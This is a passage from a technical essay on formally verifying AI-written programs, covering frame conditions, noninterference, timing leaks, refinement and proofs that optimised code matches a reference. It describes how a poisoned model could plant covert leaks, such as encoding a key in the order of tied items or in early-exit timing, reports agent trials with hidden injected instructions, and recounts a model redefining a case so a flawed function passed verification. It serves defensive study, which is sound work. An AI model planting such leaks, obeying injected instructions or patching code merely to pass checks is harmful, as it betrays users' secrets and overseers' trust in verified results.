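Gloeckle and colleagues also point out that programs in the style that is easiest to verify can be slower. Such programs often use linked lists, where a program must go through all the earlier elements to reach a later one, whereas an array gives direct access. Binary search would therefore lose most of its advantage on a linked list.

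Little data exists on how slow verified AI-written programs are in practice. Vempaty and colleagues mention resource limits as one possible reason some of their verified programs failed hidden tests. Agarwal and colleagues compared the speed of their key-value stores only with that of another verified store, so the result doesn't show whether verified code is slower than ordinary code.

### What a program may change

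A side effect is anything a program does besides returning a result, such as changing a list that the caller still needs. The `Maximum` method above can't do this, because it takes a sequence, which in Dafny is a fixed value like a number. Programs often use arrays instead, whose elements can change:

```
method Maximum(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  modifies a
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
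  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
```

A program can satisfy this contract by setting every element to 0 and returning 0. The postconditions refer to the array after the call, when 0 is its largest element. A caller who passes [5, 3, 7] gets back 0 and loses the original data.

By default, a Dafny method can't change any array or object that existed before the call. A `modifies` clause lists the exceptions, so the line `modifies a` lets the method change `a`. If someone deletes the line, Dafny rejects the program.

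When a method is supposed to change something, the contract also has to specify what must stay the same. This is called a frame condition. Suppose a shop keeps its prices in an array:

```
method SetPrice(a: array<int>, i: int, p: int)
  requires 0 <= i < a.Length
  modifies a
  ensures a[i] == p
```

A program that sets every price in the shop to p would pass. A `modifies` clause can name an array but not a single element, so the contract needs another line, in which `old` refers to the values before the call:

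```
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && k != i ==> a[k] == old(a[k])
```

Verifying the callers would often reveal that the line is missing. Without it, Dafny assumes the call may have changed any other price, so a caller that depends on one of those prices fails verification.

Dafny also has `reads` clauses, which list the arrays and objects that a function depends on. If a function `Total(a)` reads only the array `a`, then changing a different array can't affect its value, and Dafny can use this in proofs. By default, Dafny doesn't limit what a method may read.

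Rust's types express part of the frame condition. A function that receives a list as `&Vec<i64>` can normally only read it, while one that receives `&mut Vec<i64>` can also change it. Rust's ownership rules guarantee that while a function holds a `&mut` reference to a list, no other part of the program can use that list. Serbanuta and colleagues rely on this when they translate Rust into Lean. They represent a list that a function may change as an input list and an output list, and the proof doesn't have to consider other code changing it in between.

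This also prevents some cases in which two names refer to the same thing. Farchi's contract for bank transfers didn't cover the case where the source and the target might be the same account. If a Rust function takes the two accounts as separate `&mut` references, the compiler rejects a call that passes the same account twice. It can't rule this out if the function takes two account numbers, since they could be equal. The ownership rules also don't replace the extra line in `SetPrice`, because a function that may change a list may change all of it, so Verus needs a postcondition about the other elements, just as Dafny does.

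In Lean, a function of type `List Int → Int` can only compute a number from a list. To print something or write to a file, it needs a type such as `List Int → IO Int`, so a reader can see from the type that it may have side effects. But `IO` covers everything from reading the clock to deleting files, so the type doesn't show which effects the function has.

### Files, networks and other outside effects

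Proofs about files and networks are harder because the verifier models only the program's own memory. Another program can change a file between two operations, and a network can lose a message. To prove that a program saved a document, someone first has to formally describe what a write operation does to the disk. In Dafny, programmers usually declare such an operation as an external method and give it a contract, which Dafny accepts without proof.

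The benchmarks largely avoid the problem. Xie and colleagues ran Verus with a setting that forbids unproved contracts of this kind. This doesn't get in the way of competition problems that only compute an answer. Gloeckle and colleagues leave out memory shared between parts of a program and programs that do several things at once.

A contract that doesn't mention outside effects may therefore not rule them out. In Dafny, a method's contract doesn't have to declare `print` statements unless someone turns on a special option. With the default settings, a verified `Maximum` could print the whole list to a log file that other people can read.

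## Can a contract rule out leaks of information?

A verified `Maximum` can still leak data by printing its list to a log file, but a stricter contract can forbid that side effect. Information can also leak through the result itself or through how long the result takes. These leaks are harder to rule out because each run of the program can look correct on its own.

To define a leak, split the inputs into a public part p and a secret part s, and let view(p, s) be everything an observer can see when the program runs on them. Noninterference is the property that secret inputs make no difference to what the observer can see:

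∀ p, s₁, s₂: view(p, s₁) = view(p, s₂)

In other words, two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the view includes. If the view includes only the result, a program can satisfy the formula and still reveal the secret through its running time.

### Why a postcondition about one run cannot say this

Consider three programs that receive a secret bit and output a public one.

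| Program | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 | Leaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Zero` | 0 | 0 | no |
| `One` | 1 | 1 | no |
| `Copy` | 0 | 1 | yes |

A postcondition applies to each run separately. To accept both `Zero` and `One`, it must allow either output with either secret. It then also accepts `Copy`, because `Copy`'s first run is also a run of `Zero` and its second is also a run of `One`. So no postcondition can accept the two secure programs and reject the insecure one.

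A postcondition can still prevent the leak if it is stricter than secrecy requires. For example, `ensures output == 0` rejects `Copy`, but it also rejects `One`, even though `One` is secure.

Clarkson and Schneider explained this in general terms in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary property is a set of allowed runs, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. In effect it is a list of allowed programs, each represented by the set of all its runs. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and so is the requirement that the average response time over all runs stays below one second. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is an ordinary property, because one run is enough to reveal a breach. It prevents some leaks, but it also forbids a program from reading a harmless file and then sending a reply.

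In Lean, a contract can compare two runs, because a theorem can mention the same function twice:

```
theorem no_leak (p : Public) (s₁ s₂ : Secret) : f p s₁ = f p s₂
```

This covers only the result of f. A theorem can refer to a Lean function's running time only if someone adds a model of that time.

### A correct password check that leaks the password

*DALC-CT* (2026), which describes a tool for finding timing leaks, uses password comparison as an example. A version in Dafny could look like this:

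```
method Check(secret: seq<char>, guess: seq<char>) returns (ok: bool)
  requires |secret| == |guess|
  ensures ok <==> guess == secret
{
  var i := 0;
  while i < |secret|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |secret|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> guess[k] == secret[k]
  {
    if guess[i] != secret[i] { return false; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  return true;
}
```

The contract allows exactly one answer for every input, and the method always returns it. But the method stops at the first wrong character, so it takes longer the more characters match. If the secret is 7291, it behaves as follows:

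| Guess | Answer | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | false | 1 |
| 7000 | false | 2 |
| 7200 | false | 3 |
| 7290 | false | 4 |

An attacker who can measure the time can find the first character, then the second, and so on. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 different guesses, instead of up to 209 billion. In practice the attacker has to repeat each guess many times to average out noise in the measurements, but this is still far less work than trying every password.

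Strict noninterference is too much to ask of a password check, since the answer has to depend on the secret. The right requirement is that the time reveals nothing beyond the answer. For a guess g and any two secrets of the same length:

ok(g, s₁) = ok(g, s₂) → time(g, s₁) = time(g, s₂)

`Check` breaks this rule. For the guess 7000, it returns false whether the secret is 7291 or 1234, but it makes two comparisons for 7291 and one for 1234.

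The usual fix is to compare every character, even after a mismatch. In Rust, the loop body could be `diff |= guess[i] ^ secret[i]`, where `^` gives 0 for two equal bytes and `|=` keeps any difference found so far. The password is right if `diff` is still 0 at the end. Small changes can bring the leak back. The line `ok = ok && guess[i] == secret[i]` accepts the same passwords, but `&&` skips the comparison once `ok` is false.

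### Comparing two copies of the program

Verifiers are built to check single runs, so one way to prove noninterference is to turn two runs into one. Clarkson and Schneider describe this technique, known as self-composition, which earlier researchers had developed. A tool copies the program, renames every variable in the copy, and runs the two one after the other. If `steps` counts the comparisons, the requirement for the password check becomes an ordinary claim in Hoare's notation:

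{g = g′} Check; Check′ {ok = ok′ → steps = steps′}

The two copies may have different secrets. For the early-exit version, a verifier could find the counterexample above. The repaired version is easier to prove if the two loops run side by side, because "both counters are equal" is then an invariant. The tool has to copy the method's body rather than call the method twice, because Dafny and Verus use only the method's contract when they verify a call.

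Clarkson and Schneider extend the method to properties whose violation shows only when more than two runs are compared. Suppose a system splits a secret into five shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If each run outputs one share, it may take five runs to expose the secret, so the proof needs five copies of the system.

### Labels for secrets

A type system can do a cheaper check. Each variable has a label, public or secret, and anything computed from a secret is secret too. The checker rejects a program that stores a secret value in a public variable. It also has to watch the control flow:

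```
if secretBit == 1 { x := 1; } else { x := 0; }
```

Both branches store a constant, but x ends up equal to the secret bit. The checker therefore also labels the current position in the program, and this label becomes secret inside an `if` that tests a secret. *SPA* (2026) applies this rule to plans that language models write for AI agents. Each step's label combines the labels of its inputs with the label of the control flow.

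Such checks are fast and need no invariants, but they reject some harmless programs. For example, if `s` is secret, `x := s - s` always sets `x` to 0, but a checker that uses only labels will treat `x` as secret.

### Constant-time code and the compiler

Cryptographers use a similar rule against timing leaks. In constant-time code, secrets may not decide which branch the program takes or which memory address it reads, and they may not enter operations whose duration depends on the numbers involved. (The running time can still vary with public inputs, such as the length of a message.)

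Checking the source code isn't enough, because the compiler may undo the programmer's precautions. *DALC-CT* warns that optimisation can bring timing differences back. *Breaking Bad* (2024), a paper about this problem, cites an attack on an implementation of the Curve25519 algorithm. The source code was constant-time, but the program that Microsoft's 2015 compiler produced from it wasn't.

One way around this is to use a compiler that has been proved to preserve the constant-time property. Another is to examine the compiled program with a tool. *FreeSBee* (2026) does this with a timing analyser, which relies on a model of the processor, and a statistical test of whether the measured times vary with the secret. A statistical test can find a leak but can't prove that there is none.

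The AI-assisted proofs of cryptographic code from earlier sections don't cover timing. Sun and colleagues state that their result for curve25519-dalek doesn't establish that the code runs in constant time or resists side channels, which are indirect routes for leaks, such as timing. Ho and colleagues say the same of SymCrypt. Its Rust code follows the constant-time style, but the Lean proofs cover only correct results and the absence of crashes. The SymCrypt developers look for leaks by running automated tests and symbolic analysis on the compiled program.

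### seL4's proof and its assumptions

In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues applied noninterference to a whole operating-system kernel. They proved that the kernel can keep groups of programs, called partitions, from learning each other's data, except where a policy allows it. If two states of the system agree on the scheduler's data and on every partition that may send information to partition P, the theorem guarantees that P's contents will be the same after the system runs for any equal number of steps from each state.

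The kernel's full correctness proof, completed in 2009, had not ruled out leaks. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so what happens when a program gives up its own reference depends on whether another partition still has one. This can carry information between the partitions. The specification included this behaviour, so the correctness proof did not exclude it. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring a spare reference that no partition can delete. They report that some of the channels surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years.

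The proof also assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code are correct. It further assumes that the partitions are set up correctly, that no interrupt except the timer is active, and that devices don't access memory directly.

The theorem does not cover fine-grained timing. Partitions can still signal to each other through shared caches, or by making a system call just before their turn ends, which delays the next partition. Murray and colleagues argue that on ordinary modern hardware people can reduce such channels but not eliminate them.

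### The refinement paradox

Murray and colleagues proved secrecy for seL4's specification and then transferred the result to the C code. The code refines the specification, which means that the specification allows every behaviour of the code. Transferring the proof saved a great deal of work, but this method isn't valid for every definition of secrecy.

To explain the problem, Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so in that sense they don't depend on the secret. A program that always outputs h is a refinement of this system, because the system allows each of its outputs, but the program reveals the secret every time.

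The specification seemed secure because an observer who saw a 1 couldn't tell where it came from. The refinement removes the other explanations for the 1. A security definition that requires other explanations to exist can therefore hold for a specification but fail for a program that has fewer behaviours.

A stricter definition avoids this by requiring any two runs with the same public input to look the same. Refinement only removes runs, which cannot create a pair that looks different, so if the specification has this property, every refinement has it too. The system that outputs 0, 1 or h does not meet this definition, because its output can vary.

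Murray and colleagues used a definition of this stricter kind, so seL4's specification couldn't leave open any choice that users could observe. It originally did so in several places, where the C code made the choice using data that the specification didn't mention. Making the specification more exact took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The team still considered this well worth it, since they estimated that a proof directly about the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years.

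### Sending a key through the order of a list

The same problem affects ordinary contracts. Suppose a web shop sorts its products by price before it shows them to a customer. The contract requires the prices to be in order and the output to contain the same products as the input, but it doesn't specify the order of products with the same price.

Four products at the same price can appear in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, all of which satisfy the contract. If the program can also read the shop's encryption key, it can choose the order based on the key. Each page view can then leak log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, so an accomplice who knows the encoding could read a 128-bit key from 28 page views. With ten products at the same price, there are about 3.6 million orders, and six page views would be enough.

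Every page is correctly sorted, so neither a test of the results nor a proof that the program meets the contract would find anything wrong.

This route closes if the contract allows only one output. The `WithKey` line from the stable sorting contract does this, because it requires tied products to keep their original order. If f is the function that the contract defines, the argument is short:

result(p, s₁) = f(p) = result(p, s₂)

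Here p is the list of products and s is the key. This is noninterference for the result, and it follows from an ordinary postcondition about one run.

The input list must not depend on the key either. If another part of the program has already arranged the products to encode the key, a stable sort will preserve that encoding. An observer can also see more than the result. The contract for `Check` fixed its answer, but `Check` still leaked information through its timing.

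A contract can't fully determine some outputs. Encryption, for example, usually needs fresh random numbers, and a malicious program could choose numbers that encode the key. A trusted part of the system can instead supply the random numbers as an input, so that the contract determines the output again. Another remedy is to keep the key away from code that doesn't need it, which also works for the shop. A Lean function that receives only the product list can't arrange it according to the key, even if its contract doesn't specify the order of tied products.

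### Does a specification defend against planted flaws?

De Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that a specification protects against a poisoned model. This holds for any flaw that breaks the specification, even one that appears only on a single rare input. But an attacker can study the specification, just like a test suite, and look for behavior it doesn't restrict.

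In De Moura's example, a model rewrites a library for secure web connections and adds a branch that depends on the key. The proof catches the flaw because the specification requires constant-time execution. He adds that proving this would take specialised languages for reasoning about timing and memory. He cites SymCrypt as a use of Lean, but its Lean proofs wouldn't detect this branch. His claim that testing can't detect it either is too strong, because although ordinary tests of the results can't, the leakage tests on SymCrypt's compiled code look for this kind of flaw.

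A specification meant to stop deliberate leaks would need more than a correct result:

| Planted flaw | Property that rules it out |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer for one rare input | A complete postcondition |
| Tied items in an order that encodes a key | A fixed order, or noninterference for the result |
| A comparison that stops early | Constant-time execution of the compiled program |
| A key written to a log or sent over the network | Limits on outside effects |
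| An endless loop when a key bit is 1 | Termination for every valid input |
| "Random" numbers that encode a key | Random numbers from a trusted source |

A contract needs the first row as well as noninterference, because a program that ignores its input and always returns 0 leaks no secrets. The table can't be complete, because a program may leak information through something nobody thought to include in the view, such as its power use.

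### AI-written code with information-flow checks

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no AI-written program with its own machine-checked proof of noninterference or constant-time execution, though it may have missed some. The closest results come from research on AI agents, where a model writes short programs that handle private data. Researchers design a language or a checker once, and every program the model writes must be written in that language or pass that checker.

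Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, have agents write their code in a restricted form of Scala 3. Secret data arrives in a wrapper, `Classified`, and the agent can only process it with functions that have no side effects:

```
secret.map(s => s.length)             // accepted
secret.map(s => { file.write(s); s }) // rejected
```

The compiler rejects the second line because the function's type records that it uses a file. The result of the first line is classified. If the agent prints it, the user sees the value, but the agent gets only a row of asterisks. Classifying results would also stop the web shop's leak, since code that reads the key could only produce a classified list.

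The researchers tested two models with 131 trials each. In 120 of these, files or other content contained hidden instructions to reveal secrets. In the other 11, the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. The table shows how often the agent's output contained no secrets.

| Model | Type of trial | With `Classified` | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hidden instructions | 100% | 100% |
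| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Requests by the user | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Hidden instructions | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Requests by the user | 100% | 27.3% |

Without the wrapper, secrecy depended on the model's behaviour, and MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in response to 8 of the 11 direct requests. The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks with it and 83.3% without it, although Odersky and colleagues suspect that their time limits partly explain the lower figure.

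The guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, whose tracking of side effects is still experimental, and on a library of about 1,000 lines. It does not cover leaks through timing or termination. Odersky and colleagues point out that an agent could leak a bit of information by making a function run longer on some classified values than on others.

Other systems use labels to track secrets through the program. *ACE* (2025) translates a model's plan into a small language and checks, before anything runs, that data flows only to places at least as secret as its source. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tracks the labels while the program runs and proves a noninterference theorem for every program its language can express. Because a language model's answers vary randomly, the theorem compares the probabilities of what an observer sees. It doesn't cover information leaked by whether the program finishes.

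These systems give the person in charge a policy about which data is secret and where it may go, instead of a contract for each program. Like Necula's safety policy, it can serve many programs, but it doesn't require them to carry out their intended tasks. In one of Odersky and colleagues' examples, an agent compares confidential contracts and summarises what has changed, and the summary would pass every check even if it left out half of the changes.

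## Can a simple program serve as the specification of an optimised one?

Unlike a policy about secrets, a reference implementation specifies what a program should compute for every input. It is a simple program, often far too slow for real use, that defines the right answers for a faster one. The proof has to show that the two programs always give the same output, and a reviewer reads only the simple one.

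### Fibonacci numbers by recursion and by loop

The contract `ensures b == fib(n)` from the Dafny guide already works this way. Here is a version with the function it refers to:

```
function fib(n: nat): nat {
  if n <= 1 then n else fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
}

method FastFib(n: nat) returns (a: nat)
  ensures a == fib(n)
{
  a := 0;
  var b := 1;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
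    invariant a == fib(i) && b == fib(i + 1)
  {
    a, b := b, a + b;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Running the function for n = 40 takes about 331 million calls because it repeatedly recomputes the same smaller numbers, while the loop takes 40 passes.

The second invariant links the two programs. When i is 5, a is fib(5) = 5 and b is fib(6) = 8. The next pass sets a to 8 and b to 5 + 8 = 13, which are fib(6) and fib(7). In general, the new b is fib(i) + fib(i + 1), which equals fib(i + 2) by the definition of `fib`. So the invariant still holds after i goes up by 1. When the loop stops, i equals n, so a is fib(n).

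Dafny also lets a programmer attach a fast method to a slow function with the keywords `by method`. Proofs then use the function's definition, the compiled program runs the method, and Dafny checks that both give the same result.

### Refinement and simulation

Many programs don't compute one answer and stop. They keep some state and respond to a series of requests. For these, the proof has to show refinement, as in seL4: the simple program must allow every behaviour of the detailed one. The usual way to prove this is a simulation argument, which relies on a relation R between the states of the two programs. R must hold between their starting states, and every step of the detailed program must preserve it:

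if R(c, s) and c → c′, then s →\* s′ for some s′ with R(c′, s′)

Here c is a state of the detailed program, s is a state of the simple one, → is one step, and →\* is zero or more steps. The simple program's steps must also produce the same visible output as the detailed program's step. By induction, the simple program can then match every run of the detailed one.

A queue, for example, lets people add items at the end and remove them from the start. The simple program keeps one list, q. If q is a linked list, adding an item to a long queue is slow. A faster program keeps two lists, f and b, and puts each new item at the start of b. When f is empty and someone wants to remove an item, the program reverses b and uses it as the new f.

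| Step | Simple queue q | Front list f | Back list b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1, 2 and 3 | [1, 2, 3] | [] | [3, 2, 1] |
| Reverse b into f | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [] |
| Remove an item (1) | [2, 3] | [2, 3] | [] |
| Add 4 | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3] | [4] |

The relation is that q equals f followed by the reverse of b. Adding x to the start of b puts x at the end of the reversed list, which is where the simple program puts it. Reversing b into an empty f leaves the combined list unchanged, so the simple program takes no step. If the fast program moved b into f without reversing it, the relation would fail at that step, because f would be [3, 2, 1].

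The relation is part of the proof, so a model can choose it and a reviewer can skip it. But the reviewer must check how the theorem defines visible output. If the theorem didn't require both queues to return the same items, a relation that links every state to every other would satisfy it.

### Layers between the specification and the code

A single relation between the simple program and the real one becomes unwieldy when they have little in common, so large projects put a design between them. The seL4 kernel has three main layers. An abstract specification describes what each system call does, an executable design adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code adds memory layout and optimisations. In 2009, for example, the abstract specification let the scheduler choose any thread that was ready to run, the design added a search through the threads in order of priority, and the C code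 implemented that search. The later secrecy proof required an abstract specification that didn't leave the choice of thread open.

Microsoft's IronFleet project used the same structure for its distributed systems. The top layer of its key-value store is a single table. The middle layer is a protocol in which several machines each hold part of the table and exchange messages. The bottom layer is the program each machine runs, which uses real network packets and numbers of limited size.

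Each layer refines the one above it:

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours of the design ⊆ behaviours of the specification

Together, the two proofs show that the specification allows everything the code does, and the design isn't part of this conclusion. The worst a bad design can do is make one of the proofs fail, like a bad contract for the helper `Larger`, so a model can write the middle layers. People have to read the top layer and the statement that connects it to the outside world. In IronFleet, this statement specifies which network packets are consistent with each state of the table.

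### Cryptographic standards as Lean functions

Cryptography suits this approach because official standards already describe each algorithm in simple pseudocode. For Microsoft's SymCrypt library, Ho and colleagues rewrote the standards as Lean functions. The Aeneas tool translates the library's Rust code into Lean, and agents prove that the translated code gives the results the standard requires.

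Reviewers compare these functions with the standards line by line, including the loops of the number-theoretic transform. If a standard describes strings of bits, the Lean function also uses bits, even though bytes would make the proof easier. The functions can run, so the team also tests them on official inputs with published outputs. Agents and people also prove facts that should follow from the definitions, for example that decryption undoes encryption and that the tables of constants are right.

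The core of these specifications has 2,827 lines, about a sixth as many as the Rust code. Reviewers also have to read the theorems about the library's public functions.

The proof for the SHA-3 family of hash functions shows how a simulation works in production code. The standard processes a whole message at once, while SymCrypt accepts the message in pieces and can return the output the same way. To link the two, the proof adds a ghost record of every byte that has gone in or out, and the simulation relation requires SymCrypt's internal state to match what the standard prescribes for those bytes.

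An agent could not complete this proof because the code had a bug. SymCrypt produces output in blocks of 8 bytes. If one call stopped partway through a block, the next call wrote the rest of that block and then overwrote it with later blocks. The agent drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers had found the same bug independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

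Verification also exposed a bug in code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A function that compares two lists of 16-bit numbers shifted an intermediate result by 8 bits instead of 16, so it would report that the lists [0] and [65535] are equal. The function's one-line specification requires one value if the lists are equal and another if they are not.

### Cedar: proofs about the model, tests of the code

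Amazon uses a simple model in a different way for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 1,673 lines in Lean and production code of about 15,700 lines in Rust. The team proved properties of the model, for example that a request is always denied if any rule forbids it. They check that the Rust code matches the model by differential testing, not by proof. They generate millions of random rules and requests, run both programs on them and compare the answers.

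The team considered writing the production code in Lean, but few developers know the language and it has few libraries. They also judged the tools for verifying Rust too limited. The SymCrypt proofs suggest that these tools have become more capable since 2024, although Aeneas still can't handle concurrency or raw pointers.

Attempts to prove properties of the model exposed four bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks rules before anyone uses them. Testing found another 21. Comparing the Rust code with the model revealed 10 of these, and testing properties of the Rust code directly revealed the other 11, mostly in parts that had no model.

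The Rust code was not always at fault. In one case, the model wrongly rejected the network address "::". In another, the two programs measured the length of a text differently because it isn't obvious whether to count bytes or characters. The team removed the length feature from the language.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their testing missed. Three involved inputs that the generator was unlikely to produce, three involved malformed inputs that it wasn't designed to produce, and three were in functions that no test called. The team found one of the nine, an endless loop in the validator, because Lean requires a proof that the model terminates.

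So the theorems about Cedar apply to the Rust code only as far as the tests are representative. If a bug affects one random input in a billion, ten million tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. A simple model is also most likely to differ from real code on rare inputs. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) compares an absolute-value method in Dafny with a Java version on 1,000 inputs. They disagree only on −2,147,483,648, the smallest 32-bit integer, because its absolute value is too large for Java's type. A thousand random integers would almost certainly miss this case, so the test presumably included extreme values on purpose.

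### AI-optimised code with a proof of equivalence

Reference implementations suit optimisation because the original program already exists. In *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024), an early example, a model rewrites loops so that the processor handles several elements at a time. A tool called Alive2 then compares the new loop with the original, but it unrolls both first, so it checks only a fixed number of iterations. Even with this restriction, it could confirm only 38.2% of the test programs. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) points out that such checks are also often limited to numbers of certain sizes. It proposes having models write Lean proofs, which can use induction to cover any number of iterations.

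In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol the 189 reference programs from Verina and asked for faster versions, each with a Lean proof that it gives the same results as the original on all valid inputs. The model succeeded on 156 (82.5%). The median speed-up was about 12%, but some were enormous.

One of the programs finds the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence, the longest series of rising numbers that remains after deleting some elements. The original program tries both keeping and skipping each element, which can take 2ⁿ steps for n elements. The model's version fills in a table in about n² steps and ran more than 4,000 times faster. The proof needed a lemma that the table lookup gives the same number as the original recursion for every tail of the list and every possible previous element.

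Ye and colleagues also had agents translate C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean and optimise 17 of the translations. The agents produced 92 faster functions with proofs, which sped up the whole Lean programs by an average of 12%. But the optimised programs ran at about 15% of the speed of the originals. The proofs also only show that the faster functions match the Lean translations, and the researchers had tested but not proved that the translations match the originals.

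Other researchers have worked on GPU kernels, small programs that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor. Most of the computation in language models happens in these kernels, so even small speed-ups save money. The specification is usually a short program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, an automatic checker that expresses each output of both kernels as a formula and compares the formulas. Volta requires the input sizes in advance. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to write Lean proofs instead. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) had models write both the kernels and the proofs. Lean is used to prove that the results are correct, and a separate verifier to show that threads don't interfere with each other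 or access the wrong memory.

| Work | Kernels | Proved equivalent | Arithmetic in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driscoll and colleagues | 4 written by models | 4 | Exact |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 single operations, proofs by GLM 5.3 | 10 | Exact |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 combined operations, proofs by Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | Exact |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 from open-source software | 9 | Exact |
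| Browne and colleagues | 30 tasks, Claude Opus 5 | 30 (22 also proved safe) | 32-bit floating point |
| Browne and colleagues | 30 tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 (11 also proved safe) | 32-bit floating point |

The success rates are high, but the proofs don't always cover the exact program that runs. Zhang and colleagues adapted the open-source kernels first, and in nine of the ten cases this changed the behaviour slightly, for example by treating a 64-bit number as a 32-bit one. Browne and colleagues' equivalence proofs apply to a version of each kernel that runs one step at a time, and they depend on the translation to that version being correct.

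Zhang and colleagues tested whether their method rejects wrong kernels by making 42 small changes that broke verified kernels, such as removing a point where threads wait for each other. The method rejected all 42.

### Why rounding makes equivalence difficult

The last column of the table matters because computers round fractions and large numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000.

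GPU kernels are fast largely because they split long sums between threads, which changes the order of the additions. Driscoll and colleagues note that, as a result, an optimised kernel almost never matches its reference bit for bit. Requiring a proof of an exact match would rule out most useful optimisations.

Volta and LARK avoid this problem by proving that the kernels would agree if arithmetic were exact. This catches mistakes in the logic but not errors caused by rounding or by numbers too large to store. Driscoll and colleagues give the example of softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The simple version divides each e^x by the sum of all of them. The optimised version first subtracts the largest x, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic. If all four inputs are 100, the optimised version correctly gives 0.25 for each, but the simple version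 fails because e^100 is too large for a 32-bit number. Volta proves the two equivalent, so it would also accept the change if a model replaced the optimised version with the simple one.

Browne and colleagues do require an exact match, so their proofs can expose such differences. One of Claude Opus 5's kernels returned negative zero, a separate floating-point value, where the reference returned ordinary zero. GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax ignored "not a number", the result of invalid calculations like 0/0, where the reference passes it on. Lean rejected both kernels. But requiring an exact match means a kernel has to add numbers in the same order as the reference. Browne and colleagues weren't trying to produce fast kernels, so their results don't show how much this slows a kernel down.

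A theorem that the fast kernel's answer differs from the reference's by at most some small amount would be more useful to most users, but none of these three projects proves one. Zhang and colleagues check the size of the rounding errors with ordinary tests, which again cover only the inputs tried.

### Errors and accidents in the reference

A reference implementation has several advantages over a list of conditions. It determines an answer for every input, so it can't omit a clause the way a weak contract can. A malicious program also can't encode a key in its choice between permitted answers, because only one answer is permitted. Users who can't read formal logic can still run the reference implementation and judge its outputs. Programmers can write and review it without learning a new notation, because it is ordinary code. It isn't known whether they also find more of the mistakes in it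 than they would in a list of conditions.

But the reference can be wrong, and then the proof guarantees that the fast program makes the same mistake. Vojdani describes a request for a function called `fibfib`, which adds up the three previous values. The user mistakenly asked for the values at n − 1, n − 2 and n − 4, instead of n − 3. Dafny rejected this because fibfib(3) would need a value at −1. The model removed the error by defining fibfib(3) as 1, and everything passed. The function now gives 3 for n = 5, where the user wanted 4. The mistake became apparent only when a model translated the Dafny code back into ordinary language.

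Preserving errors is less of a drawback for software already in use than for new software, because other programs may depend on the existing behaviour, errors included.

A reference can also be too strict, because a simple program makes choices that users don't care about. For example, if it finds the largest element by searching from left to right, the fast version must also return the first position when several elements tie. Few users would mind getting negative zero instead of zero, but requiring an exact match would rule that out too. Zhang and colleagues rejected one of the ten open-source kernels because a thread could read a memory cell while another was writing to it. The kernel never uses the value it reads there, so the result is right, but their method forbids any such overlap.

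Ye and colleagues mention replacing equality with a weaker relation as one remedy. For the largest element, the contract could require only that `s[p] == Largest(s)`, where p is a valid position and `Largest` is the slow reference. This accepts any position of the largest element. The reviewer then has to judge the relation as well as the reference, because a relation that is too loose accepts wrong answers.

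## What must be trusted besides the specification?

A proof that a fast program matches its reference is only as reliable as its trusted base, which includes much more than the specification. The table lists the parts of the trusted base that differ among three programs from earlier sections: the `Maximum` method, the curve25519-dalek library that Sun and colleagues worked on, and the zlib program that Claude wrote in Lean.

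| | `Maximum` (Dafny) | curve25519-dalek (Verus) | zlib (Lean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the proof | Dafny, the lower-level verifier Boogie, the solver Z3 | Verus, Z3 | Lean's kernel, and the front end that turns the text into the theorem the kernel sees |
| Facts accepted without proof | None in the file | 48 axioms, Verus's standard library | Lean's standard axioms, plus any that the proof adds |
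| Compiling | Dafny's translator, then a compiler for a language such as Java or Go | The Rust compiler | Lean's compiler, then a C compiler |
| Supporting code | Dafny's runtime and the other language's libraries | Rust's core library | Lean's runtime, partly in C++ |

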